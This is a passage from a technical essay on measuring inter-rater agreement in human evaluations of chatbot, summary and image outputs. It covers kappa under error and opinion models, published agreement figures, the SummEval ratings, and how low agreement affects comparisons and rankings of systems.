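For raters who are 85% accurate, this gives a kappa of 0.49 with two categories, 0.60 with three, 0.66 with five and 0.69 with ten. The psychologist Roger Bakeman and colleagues obtained the same values in 1997 from a model of simulated raters. Observed agreement is slightly lower with ten categories (72.5%) than with two (74.5%), because two raters who are both wrong are less likely to pick the same wrong label. Kappa still rises because chance agreement falls much further, from 50% to 10%.

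*KappaAcc* (Bakeman, 2022) describes a program that performs this conversion on a table of two raters' labels. In the worked example, two observers used five codes for 120 events and reached a kappa of 0.61. Simulated observers would need to be 82% accurate to reach that kappa, or 89% accurate if there were two balanced labels. Bakeman argues that researchers should ask whether raters are accurate enough rather than whether kappa is big enough, and suggests 85% or 90% accuracy as a reasonable goal. With two balanced labels, those accuracies correspond to kappas of 0.49 and 0.64.

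### Accurate raters and rare labels

The same raters produce a lower kappa when one label is rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 answers are harmful and each rater is right 90% of the time on both kinds. Each rater flags 45 of the harmful answers and 95 of the 950 acceptable ones, so about two thirds of the flags are false alarms. If their errors are independent, the raters disagree on 180 answers. If each had flagged 140 answers at random, they would disagree on about 241, so kappa is 1 − 180/241 = 0.25. With equal numbers of harmful and acceptable answers, kappa would be 0.64.

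The textbook section *Assessing agreement using Cohen’s kappa* gives the general formula, where t is the true share of positive items:

kappa = t(1 − t) / (a(1 − a) / (2a − 1)² + t(1 − t))

For a given accuracy, kappa is highest when half the items are truly positive. Kraemer (1979) calculates in *Ramifications of a Population Model for κ as a Coefficient of Reliability* that raters who are 95% accurate reach a kappa of only 0.45 when 5% of the items are positive. Kraemer adds that few medical tests are more than 95% accurate, so 0.45 may be close to the best achievable kappa in such a population.

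A high implied accuracy is not necessarily reassuring when a label is rare. In the table above, a kappa of 0.4 with 5% positive items implies an accuracy of 94%. A rater who called every answer acceptable would be right 95% of the time but would find no harmful answers.

### The opinion model: kappa as the spread of opinion

Now suppose that no label is right or wrong. Each answer has a share p of people who would call it helpful, and the study picks raters at random from those people. Two raters will disagree about an answer with probability 2p(1 − p), and the average of this over all answers is the observed disagreement. If m is the average of p, the disagreement expected by chance is 2m(1 − m). The average of p(1 − p) equals m(1 − m) minus the variance of p, so:

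kappa = 1 − (average of p(1 − p)) / (m(1 − m)) = variance of p / (m(1 − m))

In Kraemer's definition for two labels, kappa depends on the share of people who give each answer a particular label. It is the variance of these shares across answers, divided by the largest variance they could have with the same average. The shares reach that maximum only when people are unanimous about every answer.

A kappa of 0 means that the same share of people would call each answer helpful. Kappa depends on how much this share varies between answers, so the choice of answers affects it as much as the choice of people. Suppose 70% of people would call each of 100 answers helpful, which gives a kappa of 0. If the researcher replaces half of the answers with gibberish that nobody finds helpful, kappa rises to 0.54, although opinions about the remaining answers haven't changed.

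When m is 0.5, a kappa of 0.4 means that the variance of p is 0.1. Many patterns of opinion have that variance. One is the Beta(0.75, 0.75) distribution, which covers shares between 0 and 1 and rises gently towards both ends. Kraemer shows that kappa for a Beta distribution with parameters a and b is 1/(a + b + 1), which here is 1/2.5 = 0.4. With this distribution, at least 80% of people would agree on about 48% of the answers. About 17% of the answers would be close calls, with between 40% and 60% of people in favour.

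A randomly chosen rater in this example would agree with the larger group on about 78% of the answers. A researcher who assumed that each answer had a right label might count the other 22% as mistakes, even though no rater is wrong.

### Why kappa cannot separate error from opinion

The error model fits the same variance formula. If raters are 82% accurate and half of the answers are truly helpful, the share of "helpful" ratings will be 82% for those answers and 18% for the others. The variance of these shares is 0.1, as in the Beta example. For two raters and 100 answers, both models predict the same table: the raters both say "helpful" for 35 answers, both say "not helpful" for 35, and disagree on 30.

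A third rater doesn't help in this case, because both models predict that all three raters will agree on 55 of 100 answers. With five raters, the error model predicts four-to-one splits on about 41 answers and the Beta example on about 31, but that difference would be hard to establish with so few answers. Kraemer and Uebersax both suggest comparing the spread of votes from many raters with the spread each model predicts, though Kraemer warns that it may be difficult to collect enough ratings per item.

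Even unlimited votes would show only how people divided, not why. Suppose raters are unanimous about 40% of the answers, half of them favourably, and split evenly on the rest, which also gives a kappa of 0.4. They may recognise the right label for 40% of the answers and guess for the others. Or half of the raters may want short answers and the other half thorough ones, so that 60% of the answers please only one group. Each answer would get the same split of votes in both cases. If the raters judged the answers again, those who had guessed would often change their labels, while those with a settled preference would not. *Consistency is Key* (2023) therefore proposes measuring how consistently raters repeat their own judgements.

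Real ratings probably contain both error and opinion. With balanced labels, their effects on kappa multiply. If differences of opinion alone would give a kappa of 0.5, and each rater enters the intended label 95% of the time, kappa falls to 0.5 × 0.9² = 0.405. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites an analysis of two human preference data sets that attributed fewer than 25% of disagreements to pure error. If that is typical, treating every disagreement as a mistake would badly understate how well raters of model outputs do their work.

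One interpretation of kappa holds under both models. Kraemer shows that kappa is the chance that a second rater says "yes" after the first has said "yes", minus the chance that the second says "yes" after the first has said "no". When A marked an answer as helpful, B agreed 45 times out of 60, or 75%. When A marked one as unhelpful, B still called it helpful 15 times out of 40, or 37.5%. The difference is 0.375. This calculation is exact when the two raters use each label at the same rate, as A and B do. Kappa then measures how well one person's label predicts another's, which is useful to know even if nobody can say whether the labels are right.

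### When the accuracy figure is wrong

Uebersax concludes that many different combinations of raters and cases produce the same kappa, so the quality of the judgements can't be inferred from kappa alone. Every example in the table below has two balanced labels, an average pairwise agreement of 70%, and a kappa of 0.40.

| What the raters do | Their accuracy |
|---|---|
| Two equally accurate raters make independent mistakes | 82% each |
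| One rater is always right and the other often isn't | 100% and 70% |
| Both know the right label for 40% of items and guess on the rest | 70% each |
| The same 20% of items mislead both, and they are 75% accurate on the others | 60% each |
| Four good raters work with one who guesses | 91% for four, 50% for one |
| People differ in taste, as in the Beta example | no right label |

If some items are harder than others, the usual formula overstates accuracy. Raters who know 40% of the labels and guess the rest are right 70% of the time, but the formula gives 82%. When difficulty varies, raters tend to make mistakes on the same items, even if they work separately. In an example from Uebersax, two clinicians who each have a 70% chance of recognising any patient with a disorder will both recognise 49% of those patients. If the chance is 90% for half of the patients and 50% for the other half,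 the average is still 70%, but they will both recognise 53%.

Raters who share a misleading habit can be even less accurate than their kappa suggests. Chew and colleagues point out that two raters may agree because they use the same shortcut or learned from the same examples. In the table, features such as a confident tone or clumsy phrasing might mislead both raters on a fifth of the answers. They agree on all of those answers, and their kappa is 0.40 even though their accuracy is only 60%.

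Bakeman's program uses the simulated accuracy as a minimum for the real raters, but the accuracy in both of these examples is below that minimum. The inference is sound only if the assumptions about difficulty and independent errors hold. Bakeman acknowledges that the accuracy of real observers is "unknowable", so the method uses simulated ones.

The pattern of errors also affects a model trained on the labels. Reidsma and Carletta (2008), in *Reliability Measurement without Limits*, simulated 3,000 items with five possible labels, added rating errors and trained a neural network on them. When the errors were random, the network mostly did not learn them and was more accurate than its test score suggested, because some of the test labels were wrong. When the simulated raters overused one label, the network learned to overuse it too, and its test score could be too high. In the data where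 the features were least predictive of the true label, this could happen even with a kappa above 0.8.

The opinion model treats every label as a considered view, so careless clicks and misread instructions look like differences of taste. It also suits factual questions badly, such as whether a summary contains an invented date, because these have a right answer even if most raters miss it. Since p is a share of a particular population, a kappa from one group of crowdworkers may not apply to another. With only two fixed raters, such as A and B, kappa shows how far those two people's views coincide and gives only a rough idea of how divided everyone else is.

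### What an average says about one rater

In the table above, the average kappa of 0.40 for the group of five does not describe any of the raters. The six pairs of good raters each have a kappa of about 0.67, and the four pairs that include the guesser have a kappa of 0. A researcher who converted the average into accuracy would conclude that all five raters were right 82% of the time, when four were right 91% of the time and the fifth was guessing at random.

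In *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild*, Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych (2023) recommend looking at agreement between individual raters because a single coefficient is often insufficient. In this group, the pairwise figures would immediately show which rater was guessing. With only two raters, this comparison isn't possible. A kappa of 0.40 could come from one flawless rater and one who is right 70% of the time, and their table would not show which was which.

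An average kappa can also hide differences of opinion. In the large crowd where half want short answers and half want thorough ones, two people with the same preference agree on everything, for a kappa of 1. Two with opposite preferences agree on only 40% of the answers, for a kappa of −0.2. The average over many random pairs is 0.40, although no pair has a kappa near that.

Low pairwise agreement therefore can't prove that a rater is careless. Someone who wants short answers, working with four people who want thorough ones, would also show low agreement, much as the guesser does. Wong and colleagues say that low agreement across a whole study may likewise come from unclear guidelines, difficult or ambiguous items, or lopsided labels, so researchers can't blame the raters until they have ruled these out. High agreement doesn't guarantee good data either. Passonneau and Carpenter (2014), in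 *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, call the standard agreement measures "neither necessary nor sufficient" for good data, and prefer a statistical model that estimates how certain each label is.

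## Finding out why raters disagree

A kappa of 0.375 doesn't show whether raters A and B were careless, read the instructions differently or wanted different things from a chatbot. Published figures for similar tasks show whether such a value is unusual, but not what caused it. To find the cause, researchers have to go back to the raters, and can ask them to judge some items again, check how long they took, rewrite the instructions and compare groups of raters.

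### Typical agreement on generated text

Low agreement was common well before chatbots. *Agreement is overrated* (Amidei, Piwek and Willis, 2019) surveyed 135 papers on text generation from 2008 to 2018 that included a human evaluation. Cohen's kappa averaged 0.40 in the four papers that used it, with values from 0.10 to 0.88. Fleiss' kappa averaged 0.53 and Krippendorff's alpha 0.62, in five papers each. Amidei and colleagues conclude that most of the evaluations would fall below Krippendorff's lower limit of 0.67. Only 24 of the 135 papers reported agreement at all, so the level of agreement in the other 111 is unknown. Nine of the 24 used a coefficient that did not suit their data.

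The average Cohen's kappa of 0.40 is within the range of 0.2 to 0.5 that Wong and colleagues gave for toxicity and preferences in 2021.

Recent figures vary just as widely, even within one study. In *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (Granqvist, Mercado and Genheden, 2026), five experts rated 30 answers from ChatInvent, a research assistant used at AstraZeneca. They chose one of three labels on each of four criteria. Fleiss' kappa was 0.63 for completeness but only 0.12 to 0.27 for relevance, clarity of structure and whether the assistant had kept to its intended scope. The experts had notes on what each answer should contain, which probably made completeness easier to judge.

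*LLMs as Architects and Critics for Multi-Source Opinion Summarization* (2025) reports higher agreement on summaries of product reviews, with an alpha of 0.70 across seven criteria in the first round of rating. Faithfulness was among the criteria with the highest agreement, because raters could check it against the product's details.

Raters can disagree even on a question that sounds factual. In *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (Mao, 2026), two raters judged whether later astronomy papers had answered 90 machine-generated research questions. They chose from four labels, ranging from "answered" to "not addressed", and Cohen's kappa was 0.17.

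### Typical agreement on generated images

Two recent studies of images found almost the same agreement between raters on fidelity to the prompt as on beauty, though fidelity might seem more objective. In *CulturalFrames* (2025), raters scored images made from prompts about the customs of different countries. In *From Structural Feedback to Prompt Policies* (2026), raters compared two images and chose the left, the right or a tie. The gap in agreement was wider in *LogiStory* (2026), where raters judged stories told in a series of images.

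Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Whose View of Safety?*, asked 637 people how harmful they found prompt-image pairs. *Whose Values Are Generated?* (2026) had people judge which values an image expresses.

| Study | Raters and scale | Coefficient | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| *CulturalFrames* | 3 per image, scores | Krippendorff's alpha | 0.32 fidelity, 0.28 image quality |
| *From Structural Feedback to Prompt Policies* | several per pair; left, right or tie | Fleiss' kappa | 0.43 fidelity, 0.40 aesthetics |
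| *LogiStory* | 30 in all, ordered scale | Krippendorff's alpha | 0.78 consistency, 0.82 cause and effect, 0.60 aesthetics |
| Rastogi and colleagues | about 32 per image, 5-point scale | inter-rater reliability, citing Krippendorff | 0.24 harm |
| *Whose Values Are Generated?* | 3 per image, labels | Krippendorff's alpha | 0.62 or 0.44 values |

Judging fidelity is partly interpretive. A prompt about a wedding or a festival leaves much unstated, and the raters in *CulturalFrames* could mark an image down for missing something the prompt only implied. In *Whose Values Are Generated?*, agreement also depended on what counted as evidence. Raters agreed more when they judged the image itself (alpha 0.62) than when they worked from evidence anticipated in the scenario text (0.44).

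The choice of images affects agreement at least as much as the criterion does. *LogiStory* compared eight methods of generating stories, some of which produced very similar pictures. When it recalculated alpha for just four of the methods, agreement on aesthetics rose from 0.60 to 0.86. The higher figure measures agreement when the pictures are easy to tell apart.

Rastogi and colleagues did nearly the opposite, giving priority to images on which six earlier safety judgements had split three to three. One of the six came from the person who submitted the image and five came from raters trained in safety policy. Because of this selection, their agreement score of 0.24 probably understates how well people would agree about an ordinary sample of images.

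A few published agreement figures do not measure agreement on individual items. In *What Makes a Good Generated Image?* (2025), only one person judged each pair of images, so the study calculated alpha over the ratings for each model instead. That can show whether people tended to favour the same models, but not whether two people would prefer the same image. The study's comparison with larger existing sets of human ratings is more informative. It gave Cohen's kappas from 0.34 to 0.70, depending on the criterion.

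So a kappa of 0.375 is quite ordinary for helpfulness but would be more worrying for a criterion that raters can check against a source.

### Ask raters to judge some items twice

If raters often contradict their own earlier labels, they can't be expected to agree with each other. Researchers can check for such contradictions by mixing in repeated items later in a study, far enough from the originals that raters are unlikely to remember them.

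The result also helps to separate slips from settled differences. In the previous section's example, slips on 5% of the labels lowered kappa from 0.5 to 0.405. If those raters judged the items again, each would agree with their own first round at a kappa of 0.9² = 0.81. Dividing gives back the original figure:

agreement without slips = kappa between raters / kappa of raters with themselves = 0.405 / 0.81 = 0.5

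This works when the labels are balanced and the slips are independent. With real data it is a rough guide.

Granqvist and colleagues repeated five questions in a set of 35 to see whether experts would label them the same way twice. They did so 82% of the time, with a weighted kappa of 0.69. The average weighted kappa between experts was 0.59, or 0.86 times as high, which suggests that most of their disagreement came from inconsistency rather than settled differences of view. But five questions are too few to establish this. Even with 50 repeated items per rater, a self-agreement kappa of 0.81 on two balanced labels would have a margin of error of about 0.16 either way. Both of the study's kappas also pool four criteria, one of which the experts clearly interpreted in different ways.

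High self-agreement doesn't prove that a rater's view is well considered. A rater who misread the instructions will probably misread them the same way next time, and one who remembers an item may repeat the old label.

Even skilled raters change their minds. In *The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation* (2021), English teachers rated short stories from 1 to 5. Two of them later met to rescore 60 of the cases on which the teachers had disagreed most, without seeing their earlier scores. In about 20% of these cases, one of the two contradicted their first rating. These were the hardest cases, so the rate for ordinary stories was probably lower.

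### Look for careless work

The same study shows how much hurried raters can distort the results. It used stories written by people and by GPT-2, an early language model, in response to 200 prompts. Three workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, rated each story for grammar, coherence, relevance to the prompt and likability.

Mechanical Turk records how long each task takes, but a worker can open many tasks at once and leave them running, so the researchers measured the time between submissions. One worker who appeared to spend an average of 360 seconds on a story actually spent 22, with a median of 13. The fastest teacher took about four times as long. On average, 42% of the ratings in an experiment came from workers whose median time was under 40 seconds.

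Agreement also varied from day to day. The researchers ran the same task with the same human-written stories on three days, each time with new workers who met the same requirements. Alpha for relevance was 0.27 on the first day, 0.02 on the second and 0.26 on the third. On the second day, removing workers whose median time was under 40 seconds raised the average coherence score from 3.92 to 4.33. Someone who ran the study only on that day could have concluded that people wrote no more coherently than GPT-2.

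Strict entry requirements did not solve the problem. Workers needed at least 10,000 approved tasks and could have had no more than 1% of their tasks rejected, yet 35% of the ratings were still below the time limit. The researchers suggest that requesters rarely reject bad work, so nearly everyone has a high approval rate. They recommend timing the work directly, limiting how many items one person can rate, and giving workers practice items first.

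Removing raters who work too quickly doesn't depend on their opinions, so it keeps careful raters with unusual taste, whom a rule against disagreeing with the rest could remove. The time threshold should still come from a trial of how long the task takes, since an experienced rater may work quickly and well.

Careful raters agreed better on only some criteria. On the relevance of GPT-2's stories, the teachers reached an alpha of 0.54, while the Mechanical Turk workers who saw only those stories reached 0.10. On likability, the teachers' alpha was −0.07. Although they had read and judged the stories attentively, how much one teacher liked a story barely predicted how much another did.

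### Revise the guidelines and rate again

Some disagreements disappear once the instructions are clearer. In the study of product-review summaries, alpha rose from 0.70 to 0.86 in the second round. *LLMs as Architects and Critics for Multi-Source Opinion Summarization* attributes the improved agreement on relevance to fuller guidelines that standardised which product details counted as important.

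Guidelines can also rule out a source of disagreement. *TextCanvasBench* (2026), a test of images that contain long passages of text, tells raters not to penalise an image on one criterion for personal aesthetic reasons. This should make it easier for raters to agree on that criterion, but it also makes the ratings a weaker measure of whether people like the image.

Merging labels can also raise agreement, but it loses detail. *Rethinking the Agreement in Human Evaluation Tasks* (Amidei, Piwek and Willis, 2018) cites a study in which people identified the meanings of 53 nouns. Reducing the average number of meanings per noun from 7.6 to 4 raised the average kappa from 0.463 to 0.862.

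Amidei and colleagues also tried to write their own guidelines for judging questions about short texts. Two of the researchers and two volunteers rated a batch of questions, then the researchers discussed the disagreements and revised the instructions. They repeated this several times, but some disagreement always remained. They cite a similar result in grammar annotation, where two experts with a 449-page manual still disagreed.

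Discussion between raters can bring agreement closer to 1, but Amidei and colleagues warn that another group might settle on different answers. The proper test of new guidelines is whether they also raise agreement among people who took no part in the discussion, using items that nobody has talked about. If agreement rises only among the original raters, those raters have mostly learned each other's habits.

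### See which criteria and items split

A single coefficient for a whole study can hide why raters disagree. Granqvist and colleagues report an overall Fleiss' kappa of 0.54, although the average over their four criteria can't have been more than about 0.32. The overall figure is higher because the answers did better on some criteria than on others. Pooling the criteria adds this variation, which all the experts recognise, and so lowers the agreement expected by chance and raises kappa.

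One expert judged that 1 of 30 ChatInvent answers strayed from its intended scope, while another judged that 13 did. Granqvist and colleagues describe this criterion as the least reliable of the four and attribute the gap to different readings of the rubric, which adding more raters would not have fixed.

Mao reaches a similar conclusion about the astronomy questions. The raters had worked examples and a step-by-step procedure, but it was unclear from the labels how much evidence makes a question "answered". Mao recommends fewer labels, defined by conditions that raters can check. Differences in expertise may also have contributed to the disagreement, since one rater was a non-expert, the researcher whose question-generating system was being tested, and the other was a professional annotation team.

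Raters may disagree because they interpret the question differently. If a study asks only whether an image is "harmful", some may answer for themselves and others for the public. Rastogi and colleagues asked separately how harmful people found an image and how harmful others would find it, and the differences between groups were smaller on the second question. The probability that a woman gave a higher score than a man was 0.55 on the first question and 0.52 on the second, where 0.5 would mean no difference. For Black and White raters, the corresponding figure fell from 0.57 to 0.53.

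Raters may also rank items similarly but differ in strictness. Amidei and colleagues therefore recommend reporting a correlation beside kappa. They use Goodman and Kruskal's gamma, which looks at pairs of items:

gamma = (pairs ranked the same way − pairs ranked the opposite way) / (pairs ranked the same way + pairs ranked the opposite way)

Gamma ignores any pair of items to which either rater gave the same score. In one example, three experts rated 5,822 image descriptions from 1 to 4. Fleiss' kappa was 0.52, but gamma was 0.98. The experts ranked the descriptions in nearly the same order but had different standards. When they disagreed, the second usually scored higher than the first, and the third higher than the second.

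Gamma is less convincing with only two labels. A and B's original table gives a gamma of 0.67, which counts as "large" on the scale that Amidei and colleagues use, although kappa is 0.375 and neither rater is stricter. If all 30 disagreements run in one direction, gamma is exactly 1, because the raters never rank two answers in opposite orders. *Agreement is overrated* reports a pilot result of this kind, in which three native English speakers judged the fluency of ten questions with a yes or no. Their gamma was perfect but their kappa was below 0.4, so the gamma is weak evidence of reliable judgement.

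### Compare groups of raters

If two groups have different standards or tastes, people should agree better within a group than across groups. Wong and colleagues devised cross-replication reliability to measure this. Two groups rate the same items, and each comparison pairs a rater from one group with a rater from the other:

cross-group kappa = 1 − (observed disagreement between the groups / disagreement expected by chance)

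The formula computes observed disagreement by comparing the two groups' ratings of the same item, and expected disagreement by comparing every rating from one group with every rating from the other, regardless of item. When each group gives one rating per item and the categories are unordered, the result is Cohen's kappa.

Cross-group kappa will be low if either group is inconsistent, even if their average views are identical. Wong and colleagues therefore divide it by the agreement within the groups:

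normalised value = cross-group kappa / √(kappa within the first group × kappa within the second group)

A value near 1 means that raters from different groups agree with each other about as much as raters in the same group do. In the earlier example, where some raters prefer short answers and others prefer thorough ones, kappa is 1 within each group and −0.2 between them, so the normalised value is −0.2.

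Wong and colleagues tested the method with raters in Mexico City, Budapest and Kuala Lumpur, who labelled facial expressions in videos. This task is similarly subjective to rating model outputs, although the videos were not AI-generated. The data set holds four million judgements and 31 labels.

| Label | First group | Second group | Between groups | Normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sadness | Mexico City, 0.51 | Budapest, 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.91 |
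| Awe | Mexico City, 0.12 | Budapest, 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.69 |
| Contentment | Mexico City, 0.45 | Kuala Lumpur, 0.64 | −0.03 | −0.06 |

The raters in Mexico City and Budapest recognised sadness about equally well and in the same faces. They rarely agreed on awe, but most of that disagreement was within each city, so location does not explain it. On contentment, raters in Mexico City and Kuala Lumpur each agreed fairly well among themselves, but one city's labels did not predict the other's at all. A researcher with raters in only one of the cities would have had no reason to suspect this. The coefficient can't show whether the two groups saw different emotions or understood the word "contentment" differently.

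The normalised value is unstable when agreement within the groups is close to zero. For contemplation, raters in Mexico City had a kappa of 0.05 and those in Budapest 0.12. The cross-group kappa was only 0.07, but the normalised value was 0.90. Changing any of the three kappas by a few hundredths would greatly alter the normalised value. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that the method still needs confidence intervals.

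Rastogi and colleagues applied the same idea to harmful images. They recruited raters in 30 groups, defined by gender, age and ethnicity, and divided each group's internal agreement by its agreement with everyone else. A ratio above 1 means the group's members agree more with each other than with outsiders. The ratio was 0.98 for men and 1.04 for women, but 1.30 for Black millennials and 1.39 for Black members of Generation Z, so the broad categories hid more cohesive groups within them.

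These differences account for only part of the disagreement. If a group's agreement with outsiders were 0.24, the figure for the whole study, a ratio of 1.39 would put agreement within the group at only 0.33. Two people of the same age group and ethnicity would still often disagree. A rater's demographic group is therefore a poor substitute for asking that person, and a balanced set of groups does not guarantee that every point of view is present.

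### SummEval: two consistent panels with unrelated scores

High agreement between raters can mislead, as one widely used set of ratings shows. *SummEval* (Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues, 2020) collected scores for 1,600 news summaries, which 16 systems produced from the same 100 articles. Three experts and five crowdworkers scored each summary from 1 to 5 for coherence, factual consistency, fluency and relevance. Two of the experts had published papers on summarisation and the third had written a thesis on it. The crowdworkers came from English-speaking countries and had approval rates of at least 97%.

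Krippendorff's alpha was 0.49 for the crowdworkers and 0.41 for the experts. Fabbri and colleagues considered both too low and gave the experts a second round, in which they rechecked scores that differed by more than two points. If two of the three scores were within a point of each other, only the expert who gave the third score had to look again. Otherwise, all three did. The experts could see each other's scores in this round, and their alpha then rose to 0.71.

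On a five-point scale, this procedure reopened only scores that were three or four points apart. Alpha for numerical scores squares each gap, as quadratic weights do, so resolving a few extreme conflicts can raise it a great deal. Some of the original scores were probably mistakes, and correcting them improved the data. But an expert may also change a score just because two colleagues disagree with it. Fabbri and colleagues recognised this risk and urged the experts to remain critical.

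The first-round figure of 0.41 estimates how well experts agree when they work alone. The 0.71 measures agreement among three people who had discussed their ratings, so it can't be used to predict how well three new experts would agree. The researchers would have needed another independent panel to find out whether the second round made the scores more accurate or only more alike.

The crowdworkers' average scores had almost no correlation with the experts'. In one published example, a summary has its facts right but repeats words, as in "camera camera camera". The experts' average scores were 5.0 for factual consistency and 1.7 for fluency, while the crowdworkers' were 3.2 and 2.8.

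The crowdworkers' scores were too consistent to have come from random clicking. Narayanan (2026) reanalysed both panels in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*. For coherence, the average scores from a second panel of the same kind would be expected to correlate with the first panel's at 0.79 for the experts and 0.83 for the crowdworkers. The experts' figure may be too high, since they had seen each other's scores. On all four criteria, one crowdworker's scores correlated with the average of the other four at 0.61 to 0.63, but the two panels' averages correlated with each other at only 0.006 to 0.072. Correcting for inconsistency, as in the normalised value above, raises the figure for coherence only from 0.04 to 0.05.

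Narayanan then found that differences between the 16 systems explained 18% to 34% of the variance in the experts' average scores, but only about 1% for the crowdworkers, which is what chance would produce. The source article explained 11% to 16% of the variance in the crowdworkers' scores. So the crowdworkers' scores would be useless for ranking the systems, although they would pass the usual reliability check. An AI judge's scores correlated with the experts' at 0.43 to 0.61 and with the crowdworkers' at 0.03 to 0.07.

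Fabbri and colleagues suspected that the crowdworkers' general impression of a summary had influenced all four scores. Narayanan finds that this happened to some extent but that it can't explain the gap, because the panels' overall scores correlate at only 0.068. Summary length doesn't explain the gap either, and the cause remains unknown.

About two thirds of the variance in the crowdworkers' average scores is neither random error nor tied to the article or the system. The crowdworkers apparently agreed on something that varied between summaries but was unrelated to what the experts saw. Their scores may have been attached to the wrong summaries of the right articles. The crowdworkers would then still agree with each other, and their scores would vary by article but not by system. Collusion, which Wong and colleagues mention as a possible cause of unusually high agreement in a crowd, might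 also produce consistent scores with little connection to the text. Nobody has established either explanation, and the original rating records would be the place to check.

### Should researchers train disagreement away?

For some criteria, there is good evidence that low agreement is a fault. When the English teachers discussed the cases they still disagreed on after rescoring, they reached a consensus on 80% of the stories. Some had missed a reference, and others disagreed about whether slang counts as bad grammar, which a better rubric could settle in advance. The remaining disagreements arose because some teachers were stricter than others.

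But the researchers left likability out of that discussion because they considered it too subjective, and they did not ask the teachers to score it again. The near-zero agreement on likability seems to come from different tastes, but without repeat ratings, it could also come from individual teachers judging inconsistently.

Amidei and colleagues argue that disagreement about language quality is partly irreducible, and that forcing it down could reward text that sounds less human. Their experiment only weakly supports the claim that it is irreducible, because a small group's failure to agree after several rounds doesn't rule out that better guidelines would help. Still, the danger they describe is real. In *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, Kraus and Kroll (2025) recall a study of television violence whose researchers had worked hard to get raters to agree. Their scheme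 put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as *Walker, Texas Ranger*, a crime series full of fights. The raters applied the rules consistently, but few viewers would have accepted the result.

Kraus and Kroll propose using the type of task to decide how to treat disagreement. Counting the words in a document has one right answer, so any disagreement is an error. Identifying what an image shows needs judgement, but guidelines can cover most cases. Judging whether a text is sexist draws on people's own beliefs and experience, so researchers should keep the differences. They add that people make mistakes on subjective questions too, so not every response is equally valid.

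Helpfulness doesn't fit neatly into this scheme because it combines three questions. Guidelines can mostly settle whether a chatbot answered the question, whether its facts are right has a definite answer, and whether it went into enough detail depends on the reader. When raters give a single helpfulness rating, they may be disagreeing about any of these. Separate questions would let researchers train raters on the first two and record the spread of opinion on the third.

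For criteria that remain matters of opinion, low agreement should be treated as information only if raters pass the earlier tests by mostly repeating their own labels when they rate the same items again, taking enough time, and explaining their choices in ways that fit the question. If they do, further training would teach them to report the researcher's preference instead of their own. Researchers who still hold a second round should keep and publish the independent scores from the first, because nobody can recover them from the revised ones.

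## Which conclusions survive low agreement

Raters who work carefully, understand the instructions and give the same label when they see an item again may still reach a kappa of only 0.25 with each other. Such ratings support some conclusions better than others. A comparison of two systems averages over many items, so random errors partly cancel out. They don't cancel out in the label of a single answer, and they can bias an estimate such as "12% of outputs are harmful" upward or downward.

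### One system beats another

Imagine that a new chatbot truly gives a better answer than an old one on 60% of prompts, and that one rater judges each prompt. Under the error model, a kappa of about 0.25 means that the raters are 75% accurate. They will correctly choose the new chatbot on 0.6 × 0.75 = 45% of prompts and wrongly choose it on 0.4 × 0.25 = 10%. Its observed win rate is therefore 55%, and its lead over an even split has halved from ten percentage points to five. For raters with accuracy a:

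observed win rate − 0.5 = (2a − 1) × (true win rate − 0.5)

With balanced labels, 2a − 1 is the square root of kappa, so random error multiplies the lead by roughly that amount. A smaller lead takes more judgements to detect. For a test at the 5% level with 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real lead, the approximate number is:

judgements needed = 2 / (observed win rate − 0.5)²

Because the formula squares the lead, the required sample size grows by a factor of about 1/kappa. The table gives more exact figures for a true win rate of 60%.

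| Kappa | Observed win rate | Judgements needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 60.0% | 194 |
| 0.60 | 57.7% | 325 |
| 0.40 | 56.3% | 489 |
| 0.25 | 55.0% | 783 |
| 0.10 | 53.2% | 1,960 |

The square root comes from a formula that Charles Spearman published in 1904 and that Wong and colleagues build on:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one measure) × √(reliability of the other)

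Researchers know which system wrote each answer, so only the raters' unreliability reduces the correlation between system and rating. Kappa can stand in for reliability because it equals the ordinary correlation between the raters' labels when there are two possible labels and both raters use each one equally often.

On a numerical scale, random errors that average out to zero add scatter to the difference between two systems' mean scores without shrinking it. The sample still has to grow by a factor of about one over the reliability to detect that difference equally well.

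Under the opinion model, raters disagree because they want different things, so 55% is the true share of judgements in favour of the new chatbot, and correcting it to 60% would be a mistake. The study still needs about 780 judgements because that share is only five points above an even split.

One chatbot can have a large lead over another even when kappa is 0. If 70% of people prefer the new chatbot on every prompt, kappa is 0, but about 50 judgements are enough to detect the lead. Discarding the ratings because of the kappa would lose a clear result. Raters who toss coins also have a kappa of 0, but they would split evenly between the two chatbots. Raters who mostly choose the left-hand answer could produce a false lead if the new chatbot always appeared on the left, so the study has to randomise the order.

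### A ranking of many systems

A ranking combines many comparisons between pairs of systems, and the closest ones are the hardest to get right. If one system is better than its neighbour on 52% of prompts, perfectly accurate raters would need about 4,900 judgements to detect the difference, and raters with a kappa of 0.25 would need about 19,600.

In *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2024), professional translators marked errors in machine translations. The 15 English–German systems had average penalty scores from 0.81 to 2.96, but three of them scored 1.16, 1.17 and 1.18. Such data can easily show that the system with the highest penalty is worse than the one with the lowest, but the order of the three close systems may change from one study to the next.

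Two translators often ranked the systems differently on a single document. The average Kendall's tau, a rank correlation that is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.40 for English–German and 0.29 for English–Chinese. When the rankings were based on all the documents both translators had rated, tau rose to 0.69 for English–German and 0.85 for English–Chinese. The English–Chinese translators agreed less on single documents but more on the overall ranking, so agreement on individual items is a poor guide to agreement on overall rankings.

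Riley and colleagues also simulated repeated studies by drawing different subsets of the ratings. They counted how often every significant difference in one study had the same direction in another. For English–German, this happened about twice as often when the same translator had to judge every system's version of a document as when there was no such rule. Under that rule, a strict translator penalises all the systems alike.

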